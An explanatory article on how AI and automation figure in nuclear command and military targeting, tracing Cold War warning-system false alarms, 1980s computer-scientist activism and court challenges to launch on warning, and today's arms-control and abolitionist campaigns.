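# Public and Activist Responses to AI in Nuclear and Military Decision Making

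## Nuclear command, the uses of AI in it, and the people who object

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, track moving objects and pick out possible targets. The nine states with nuclear weapons are also deciding how much AI to allow into the systems that would warn them of a nuclear attack and carry their orders. Disarmament campaigners, arms control specialists, scientists, religious leaders and technology workers have objected to one or both of these developments. Their reasons sometimes conflict, and some commanders and analysts have responded to their objections.

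Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry or withhold an order to use nuclear weapons. It serves nuclear deterrence, which is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing the opponent that nuclear retaliation would follow. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American system as a patchwork of over 250 components that accumulated over decades; the Congressional Research Service (2024) cites an estimate of 204. The system has to satisfy what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement. A president's order must always reach crews who can execute it, even during an attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These two demands conflict, and much of the argument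 about AI is about which of them it would help.

Most of what outsiders know concerns the United States, the least secretive of the nuclear powers. Even there, Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, found no official source that ties AI specifically to nuclear forces, so some guesswork is unavoidable. The term AI also covers different kinds of software. Rule-based software follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, and nuclear forces have used it since the Cold War. Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data and can act in ways its designers didn't expect. Generative AI, such as chatbots, produces new text or images, sometimes including false statements that sound confident. Saltini wants a firm distinction between rule-based software and the newer kinds because they fail in different ways.

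### From a warning to a launch

If a country launches an intercontinental missile at the United States, American satellites detect the heat of its engine within minutes. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it through the middle of its flight. The whole flight can take less than thirty minutes.

Detection and tracking are already partly automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two efforts to automate them further. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The software is meant to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that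 analysts might miss. Both projects were still in development when announced and not yet in use for nuclear warning.

Officers next have to decide whether an apparent launch is a test, a satellite going into orbit, a fault in the equipment or an attack. The United States already uses "classic", rule-based AI to merge data from several command centres for early warning, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a February 2025 workshop. Researchers have suggested that a program could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot odd readings from a broken sensor. Agahi thinks these uses could help operators dismiss false alarms, but adds that recognising a threat, unlike recognising a launch, takes political and military context that the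 software may lack.

If the warning still looks real, senior officials confer with the president. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon supports that conference, and Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, supplies the options. Planners write most of those options long beforehand because ten minutes is too short to devise a war plan. The proposals for AI are more ambitious at this stage, and include revising plans during a crisis, predicting what an adversary will do, and comparing possible responses. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, reads this passage as growing momentum toward bringing AI into NC3, though in it Cotton states an intention and names no system in service.

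The workshop's participants considered planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI. (Decision support is software that sorts information or proposes options while a person formally decides.) They reasoned that AI works best where people can measure success, have real data and have time to check the output. A nuclear crisis offers almost none of these conditions. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a machine-learning system on.

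The decision belongs to the president alone, and the time available to make it depends heavily on nuclear posture. Launch on warning allows a state to retaliate once sensors report incoming missiles, before any of them lands. The United States keeps this option for its land-based missiles, though its officials tend to call it "launch under attack" and require warning from several independent sensors. Su and colleagues call the official term misleading, since the American missiles would leave before the attacking warheads exploded. Detection, assessment and conference all take place within the same half hour, which leaves the president only minutes to decide. A leader who planned to ride out the attack would have longer. Where AI is proposed as a way to give the president more time, changes in doctrine might therefore do the same at less risk. The workshop's participants knew of no agreed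 American method for comparing these options.

Once the president decides, command posts send an Emergency Action Message to missile silos, bombers and submarines over land lines, satellites and specially equipped aircraft. AI might help to verify the sender's identity or keep a damaged link usable. Cotton has called secure communications a promising use, but this too remains a prospect. The crews who receive the authorisation carry out the launch. Rule-based programs have long supported this work. Saltini lists missile guidance, targeting and the logistics of launch orders among their Cold War uses.

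Maintenance is the least controversial use on the list. Software that predicts when a part will fail can make weapons safer without affecting decisions about using them, and workshop participants agreed that it carried little risk. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also lists predictive maintenance as a possible benefit, along with operational planning, which the workshop participants were much warier of. AI could also be used in training and war games, where Saltini thinks even a chatbot's fabrications could be useful, because staff can still practice on an implausible scenario.

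Specialists appear to disagree about how much AI is in nuclear command today. The workshop's participants said that it was already present in early warning and signals processing. Seven months later, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he called indirect use "all but certain". Part of the disagreement disappears if rule-based software is not counted as AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) treats automation and AI as decades-old fixtures of nuclear operations and examines only what "novel" AI would change. Some disagreement probably remains because the evidence that would settle it is secret.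 Public evidence clearly shows that warning and guidance have long used automation, and that machine learning is under development for warning, but nobody outside government can say whether generative AI has any role.

### Why the argument is about advice

Almost nobody proposes that AI should decide to launch nuclear weapons. The best-known exception is "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", an article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, carried on its news page in 2019. They feared that faster weapons would leave a president no time to respond, and suggested an automated system that could respond in time. They repeated the call in 2024, but few people have supported it.

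AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the most important decision of their lives, so Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping gave up nothing that either had wanted when they agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There are also institutional reasons not to automate a launch. It would be hard to reconcile with the "never" half of the always/never requirement, and Congress made it US policy in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

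A ban on machine launch does not cover what happens before the decision to launch. A president who has never seen the raw sensor data acts on information that other people and their machines have assembled. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan told an audience in Washington that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up the cycle of decisions. On this view, even a sincere ban covers only the part of the problem that was already under control.

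Much of the dispute is about two phrases, "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". With a human in the loop, a system cannot complete a given action until a person approves it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* recounts that the phrase has historically meant somewhat more in nuclear command, where a person checked and analysed what the warning systems reported, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires that the person understands the system, has time to judge, can intervene and can be held responsible. If a president had four minutes left to decide and saw one recommended option from a program that no one in the room could explain, there would be a human in the loop, but it would be much harder to say whether the control was meaningful. Automation bias, the tendency to accept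 a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes the question harder still.

Su and colleagues found that states have yet to specify which actions must stay under human oversight. Official statements also differ in scope. Biden and Xi spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Cotton promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Read literally, "informing" includes the software that merges radar tracks, and a person cannot approve each of its steps in the time available. So either the promise is less strict than it sounds, or it would rule out much of what Strategic Command hopes to do.

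### Where conventional war comes in

The AI that has drawn the most protest is used in conventional rather than nuclear warfare, to select bombing targets or steer drones. An autonomous weapon, which campaigners often call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Target-selection software usually counts as decision support instead, because an officer approves the strike. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets during the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran, and that this greatly shortened the process. Agahi connects the danger of relying on unverified AI assessments with the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

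A mistaken nuclear strike would be far worse than a mistaken conventional one, and an argument against using AI in conventional strikes does not automatically apply to nuclear ones. But the two kinds of decision share equipment. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how commanders now use early-warning and communications systems once reserved for nuclear operations in conventional ones too, because sharing is cheaper and more convenient. Information from conventional systems can also reach nuclear decisions. Shanahan gives the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to military imagery. Its output can pass through a series of assessments to a president, and by then nobody may remember that AI was involved. Such sharing is set to increase. US military leaders see a key role for AI in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American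 missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026).

AI used outside nuclear command can also make nuclear command more dangerous. In May 2025 India fired conventional BrahMos cruise missiles, which carry AI-based guidance, at Pakistan, and one hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile held a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to speed up its own response with AI. They also describe a slower form of this pressure, in which AI helps one state to find another's submarines and mobile launchers. The second state may then doubt that it could retaliate after an attack, and may adopt launch on warning.

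### The treaties and the groups

Campaigners repeatedly refer to three treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-armed and obliges all its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but are not parties to it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since January 2021, bans the weapons outright for its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single government can block agreement. Nuclear arms control has suffered recent setbacks. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START,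 the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the year's NPT review conference ended without an agreed text.

Pugwash, the oldest of the main groups, is a series of conferences where scientists from rival states have discussed nuclear danger since 1957. American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in 1980 to make the medical case against nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that grew out of IPPNW, won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work toward the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW).

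The Arms Control Association is an American membership organisation that promotes public support for arms control, and its magazine has become a main venue for this debate. Its *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, also American, presses governments to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are periodic independent examinations of how well a state's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that these reviews must now cover AI, because old assumptions, such as that a system behaves largely as designed, may no longer hold. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the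 dangers of advanced AI in general. It also funds research, including a workshop it co-organised, which is the source of much of the list of uses above.

These groups and their opponents hold four positions. Abolitionists believe the weapons themselves are the danger and AI is one more reason to get rid of them. Others expect the arsenals to last for some time and want binding limits on what AI may do in nuclear command. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, along with some of the engineers who might otherwise build them, oppose these weapons and refuse to work on them. Some commanders and deterrence specialists want to use AI carefully and think the campaigners have misdescribed the risk.

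## Protest against computers in nuclear war before modern AI

In the early 1980s, computer scientists and peace activists raised many of today's objections to AI in nuclear command. They were objecting to ordinary rule-based software, after American warning computers had given several false alarms of Soviet attacks.

### The false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain, used computers to analyse data from satellites and radars and sent the results to other command posts. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including over 200 missiles from submarines. Ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard.

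The attack was a test scenario. Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), from a research institute that publishes declassified records, calls this a distortion. Software being tested had somehow reached the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memo, now public in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw within sixty seconds that something was wrong. Their posts also received data straight from the sensors, which had detected nothing. A conference of duty officers judged the attack spurious in under six minutes, though according to the Air Force Historical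 Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to be confident of this. Brown added that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association wrote that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's version seems more likely because he was writing within two weeks about forces under his own authority, though he had an obvious motive to reassure Carter.

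The story leaked within days. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting and noted that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence".

A broken part caused the next public scare. At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD, when asked, had no sign of any launch. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data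 were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and each post saw different data. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to their Armed Services Committee, explained the fault. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to check its lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles, and a failed 46-cent chip was randomly turning some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what was being sent. They left the equipment running in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced a second false alarm, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that engineers could not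 make the chip fail again under test.

The most repeated story from these months is hard to date. Colonel William Odom phoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on the way, then phoned again to raise the number to 2,200. He called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, and Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 in the morning and a chip turning zeros into twos would produce a number like 2,200. A later Archive posting gives 1,400 missiles for the November screens.

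The Pentagon said it disclosed the June alarms only because hints of them had reached the press. An earlier alarm, on 28 May, did not enter the public record until 2012.

Senators Hart and Goldwater did not consider these false alarms near misses. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers had held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, 147 about possible threats, and four at the next level up, but never the kind that brings in the president. The senators wrote that the machinery had produced bad information but "the human part correctly evaluated it". Colonel Odom was less comfortable after a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile off Oregon on 3 October 1979. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) records that he was left wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The political scientist Scott Sagan later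 objected that the officers had been lucky in their circumstances. They might have been much jumpier, he argued, if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm three weeks after it shot down a South Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a bunker near Moscow, a satellite warning system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. According to Physics Today, he reasoned that the Americans would attack with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellite had registered sunlight on cloud tops as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

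Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. According to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, he flagged the incident as a false alarm. According to a press article in the National Security Archive's collection, he decided not to notify his superiors. In both accounts, he did not pass the warning on as real. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had, so it is unclear whether he prevented a war. They first praised him, then reprimanded him over his paperwork.

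The public learned of Petrov only in the 1990s, so campaigners in the 1980s could not use his story, which is now the one campaigners tell most often. They had to argue from American failures. Alan Borning (1987) wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that he had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed.

### Computer scientists organise

In October 1981, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and at Stanford started a discussion group on a computer message system, according to the guide to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. They wanted to know what people in their field could do for nuclear disarmament. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career on a military air defence network. By the summer of 1982 the group had taken the name Computer Professionals for Social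 Responsibility (CPSR). It copied its local chapters and its appeal to expertise from Physicians for Social Responsibility, an existing doctors' group.

Members of the new group disagreed over whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history based on the group's archives and on interviews, describes internal debates on this question, often led by the researcher Lucy Suchman. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured the technical argument, and the group became known for it. This argument let members speak with authority on software without having to agree on politics. But an objection based on what computers cannot do loses its force if later computers can do it.

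Their first big target was Strategic Computing, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 1983. The programme cost about a billion dollars over ten years and promised a driverless vehicle, an AI assistant for pilots and a system to help manage an aircraft carrier battle group. None of these was a nuclear launch system, but Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought the research could lead to one. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, they argued that AI, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They considered this limit fundamental and concluded that nobody should use AI for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Many of their colleagues, including some at Xerox, disagreed because the programme would pay for years of basic research. DARPA's managers seem to have had similar priorities, since they included the military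 applications partly to satisfy the generals and justify the money to Congress.

CPSR also opposed launch on warning. Borning, a computer scientist, set out the case against it in detail, and presented an early version to the 1984 congress of the doctors' group IPPNW. He agreed that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had brought the United States nowhere near war, because people had had time to notice the errors. He worried that launch on warning would take that time away. Missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, so planners were tempted to launch theirs before they could be hit. That would require an exceedingly reliable warning system, but nobody had ever tested the American and Soviet systems with both sides on high alert. Each side might mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Borning expected governments to put the policy into effect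 only in a crisis. They would then be relying on doubtful equipment when officers were least willing to dismiss a warning.

Borning's best example of an unanticipated situation was a false alarm in 1960. NORAD's system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. The radar was working properly, but its designers had not considered the moon.

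Some activists disliked this focus on reliability. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* argued that launch on warning was as much a political problem as a technical one. If unreliable computers were the only objection, a perfect warning system would make the policy acceptable.

### Launch on warning in court

With CPSR's backing, Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford, sued Caspar Weinberger, President Ronald Reagan's defense secretary. He asked the court to declare it unconstitutional to launch missiles on an electronic warning before anyone had confirmed hostilities.

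According to the transcript of the appeal hearing in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (Ninth Circuit, 1985), Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, made two arguments against launch on warning. She said that only Congress can declare war, and that missiles fired in response to a false warning would start one without a vote. She also argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the president, and that launch on warning handed that power to a computer. Congress could remove the first objection by approving the policy, but not the second.

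The government's lawyer, John Penrose, did not defend launch on warning on its merits. He said the issue was whether courts should consider the policy at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" (the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens). When he suggested that a nuclear launch would at least be limited in time, a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". The judges understood Johnson's theory, restating it as an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone". But a judge also suggested that the ability to respond so fast might deter an attack.

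Two courts ruled against Johnson, for different reasons. The trial judge dismissed the case in 1984 because it raised political questions that courts are not competent to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Neither court decided whether a president may delegate the decision to launch to a machine.

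The missing evidence was classified. Using records that were later declassified, the National Security Archive (2019) described launch on warning as a feature of American strategy since the late 1970s. The records only partly support Johnson. They show that planners wanted the ability to launch promptly, but a president could have that ability and still make the decision. Johnson's stronger point was that a few minutes might be too little time for real judgment. Another challenge by a Californian reached the same appeals court in 1988, where Judge Beezer wrote the opinion, but it did not end launch on warning either.

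### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for automatic defences that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Critics called it Star Wars. The program's managers recruited David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, to a panel advising on its computers, but he resigned in 1985. He did not share all of the objections that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) had to computers in nuclear weapons research, which made him a valuable ally, and CPSR circulated his papers widely.

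Parnas wrote in his letter that the system's stated goals "cannot be attained". Programmers would have to write software for a battle against missiles and decoys whose behaviour they could not know in advance. They could never test the whole system under realistic conditions, since that would take a nuclear attack. Engineers normally find the worst errors in large programs by using them, but this system's first real use would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Even if the programmers happened to get the software right, he argued, nobody would have good grounds for trusting it.

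Parnas was also scathing about the panel. "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone," he wrote of its first sittings, adding that several speakers seemed delighted by technical problems that had no solution. The remaining members disagreed with him, concluding in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers split the defence into loosely coordinated parts that could work independently. This would make each part easier to test, but it would not provide the realistic test of the whole system that Parnas had asked for.

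### The Freeze and *WarGames*

CPSR was much smaller than the movement around it, and did not reach its peak of 3,100 members until 1988–89. The Nuclear Freeze campaign grew out of a short text that the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote in 1980, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That November, eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze approved it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution.

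Forsberg's demand did not mention computers. She did warn that more accurate missiles would add to the pressure to fire first in a crisis, which is close to Borning's worry, but her remedy was to stop the missiles. Fixing or banning the software would have left the arms race as it was. News of the false alarms did reach people other than specialists. In April 1981, Sheena Phillips told readers of Harvard's student newspaper that unreliable warning computers and launch on warning made accidental war more likely. Still, Finn and DuPont judge that CPSR stood out among anti-nuclear groups because it questioned the reliability of the computers, which suggests that most of the movement did not. The Freeze probably treated computer error as one more reason for alarm, and only the specialists built a programme around it.

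Hollywood did more than CPSR could to popularize the subject. In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, Air Force officials put a computer in charge of launching missiles after too many officers fail to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager breaks into the computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a simulated war that NORAD mistakes for a real one. The Air Force Historical Foundation says the November 1979 alarm inspired the film, but its account is weak evidence because it wrongly dates the film to 1980.

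The film influenced government policy on computer security, but not on nuclear launch. Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it opened and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's later account, Vessey told him about a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. This responded to the film's hacking plot, but there was no policy response to the decision that begins it, which is to take the officers out of the missile silos.

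### Perimeter

While American audiences were watching a fictional launch computer, Soviet engineers were working on Perimeter, a system that partly resembled one. Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. Under specified conditions, such as lost contact with the leadership and signs of nuclear explosions, Perimeter allowed a few officers in a deep bunker to launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

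The evidence suggests that Perimeter, often called a doomsday machine, was semi-automatic. The machinery checked whether the conditions for a launch were met, officers in a bunker decided whether to proceed, and the machinery then transmitted the orders. This was a weak safeguard by American standards. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was uneasy that so few people, with so much automation, could set off a launch. But a leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depends on acting within minutes. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Only Russian records could show how its automation has changed since the 1980s.

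### From the 1980s to the present campaigns

After the Cold War, CPSR's members turned to online privacy and civil liberties, helped by a $275,000 donation from the newly founded Electronic Frontier Foundation in 1990. Membership had fallen to 1,800 by 1995, and the group eventually dissolved. Public Sphere Project's dissolution notice, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, states that the group began questioning Strategic Computing in 1981, but the programme did not exist until 1983. The physicians' organisations survived, and today's campaigns against AI in nuclear command owe more to them institutionally than to the computer scientists.

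Several of the computer scientists' arguments still apply. In 1987 Borning worried about software that would merge data from many sensors because people could no longer keep up. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit proposed something similar in September 2026. Parnas's question about testing applies both to the Golden Dome missile shield and to any program that advises a president in a nuclear crisis. Even Johnson got a little of what he wanted when Congress wrote the principle of positive human action into its defence act for 2025, although the act did not change the policy of launch on warning.

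But people now fear a different kind of error. The officers in June 1980 caught the fault partly because it looked like nonsense, with random twos that came and went and differed between screens. A modern program could give every command post the same wrong assessment, in fluent prose and with plausible reasons.

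## The case for abolishing the weapons

Today's abolitionists treat AI much as the Freeze campaigners treated computer error, as another argument against weapons they already considered too dangerous to keep. They argue that rules for AI could at best remove the danger that AI adds.

### The humanitarian frame

A frame is a way of describing an issue that identifies its cause, who is responsible and the remedy. Governments with nuclear weapons usually frame them as a security issue, in which a hostile rival causes the danger and the remedy is a credible deterrent, perhaps with limits on the number of weapons. In the humanitarian frame, the weapons themselves are the cause, whoever owns them. Every state that keeps nuclear weapons or relies on an ally's is responsible, and the remedy is a ban.

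Campaigners had used this approach to win treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions would do to people and the climate, and 122 states voted to adopt the TPNW in 2017. The approach suited states without nuclear weapons, which had little to offer in a negotiation about warheads and warning times but would also suffer from fallout and famine.

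Much of the case rests on the practical claim that nobody could help the victims of a nuclear attack. Masako Wada was a year old when the United States bombed Nagasaki, and is now assistant secretary-general of Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese confederation of atomic bomb survivors that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. Jiji Press' *No Means of Relief if Nuclear Weapons Used* (2026) quotes her telling a United Nations conference in September that "no country or international organization has the means to provide relief". Jiro Hamasumi, the confederation's secretary-general, was in the womb when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Jiji Press' *Hidankyo Official Calls A-Bombs Devil's Weapons in NPT Speech* (2026) quotes him telling the NPT review conference in May that the bombs "cannot coexist with humanity".

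The survivors also reject deterrence. Wada told scientists in Chicago that it "cannot save humanity", The Japan Times reported. The International Peace Bureau's *Hiroshima International Declaration* argues that deterrence consists of threatening to do to other nations what the United States did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a moral objection that would hold even if deterrence never failed.

Abolitionists also have a legal argument. In July 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, because it conflicts with the rules against indiscriminate harm and unnecessary suffering. Common Dreams (2026), an American progressive news site, marked the opinion's thirtieth anniversary with an article that called reliance on the weapons a state of "risk, immorality, and illegality" but acknowledged that the court did not cover every circumstance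 or assess deterrence.

The humanitarian case for abolition does not depend on AI. ICAN, the coalition behind much of the campaign for the TPNW, treats AI as important only because it makes a mistake more likely. The radiation and famine would be the same whether a person or a program had made the mistake. This helps campaigners because their case still holds if predictions about AI turn out to be wrong. It also means that the humanitarian argument gives no guidance on which uses of AI are worse than others.

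### How ICAN took up the subject

ICAN's work on AI started with a one-day meeting in Geneva on 27 November, probably in 2019. According to ICAN, about a dozen academics, policy makers and activists attended, and nearly all agreed that AI and cyberattacks would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. They had little confidence in any easy solution. They spent part of the day on how to explain the problem to a public that had heard little about it. They also discussed using new technology to check whether states have disarmed, which abolitionists would welcome.

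ICAN's briefing paper *Emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks* argued that reducing only the additional risk from new technology is not an adequate response to an "intolerable nuclear status quo". The campaign still holds this position.

Part of the case for abolition is the worry that a government that promises to keep humans in control can present its arsenal as responsibly managed, and that people may then accept the remaining danger. ICAN calls responsible management of "a genocidal capability" an illusion. If the worry is right, a successful campaign for human control could make abolition harder. But this prediction about how governments and voters react needs its own evidence.

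Melissa Parke, a former Australian minister for international development who now directs ICAN, made the fuller case in November 2023, days after Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit. Parke (2023) complained that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had not mentioned AI in nuclear weapons systems. She gave several reasons why having a human make the final decision would not be enough. The people in charge cannot see how a machine-learning program reaches its output, so they may not notice if it has gone wrong or an enemy has tampered with it. She quoted the psychologist John Hawley, who concluded in 2017 that humans are "very poor" at supervising automated systems and stepping in when needed. AI in sensors and targeting would also shorten the time for a decision, even if it played no part in making it. And if AI made submarines easier to find, their owners might deploy their weapons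 earlier in a conflict for fear of losing them.

Parke wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but only as a first step. She wrote that all governments should join the TPNW and that nuclear-armed states should stop modernising their arsenals, even when the modernisation is meant to protect the weapons from cyberattack.

Two of Parke's points are weaker than they look. The claim about time could go either way, because software that quickly dismissed a false alarm would give a president longer to think. She also wrote that a prompt report from Stanislav Petrov in 1983 would "surely" have triggered retaliation, which nobody can know. His story also isn't clearly an argument against AI, since a better program might not have raised the alarm. Hawley's finding probably gives Parke her best answer. Petrov already distrusted his satellites, but an officer whose software had been right for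 ten years would be much less likely to doubt it.

### The doctors and the Pope

The physicians' federation IPPNW works closely with ICAN. In January 2025 the two groups and Pugwash held an online event, "Autonomous Armageddon", with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, and Terumi Tanaka, a co-chair of the atomic bomb survivors' group Nihon Hidankyo. This seems to have been the survivors' most direct involvement in the campaign about AI. That October, IPPNW set up a working group on the subject at its world congress in Nagasaki.

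IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* demands that the nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of nuclear command and control while work toward abolition continues. The federation calls for a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons systems. This is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, which would still let AI sort radar data and rank options.

A "permanent" firewall would stay in place however good AI became, so the case for it also avoids the weakness of the computer scientists' technical argument in the 1980s.

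The scope of such a ban would be hard to define, though. IPPNW wants it to cover "AI and related technologies" but does not specify the related technologies. A broad reading would include the rule-based programs that have merged warning data for decades, so nuclear-armed states would have to rebuild their warning systems to comply. A narrower ban on machine learning would be more practical, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from other software inside some of states' most secret systems.

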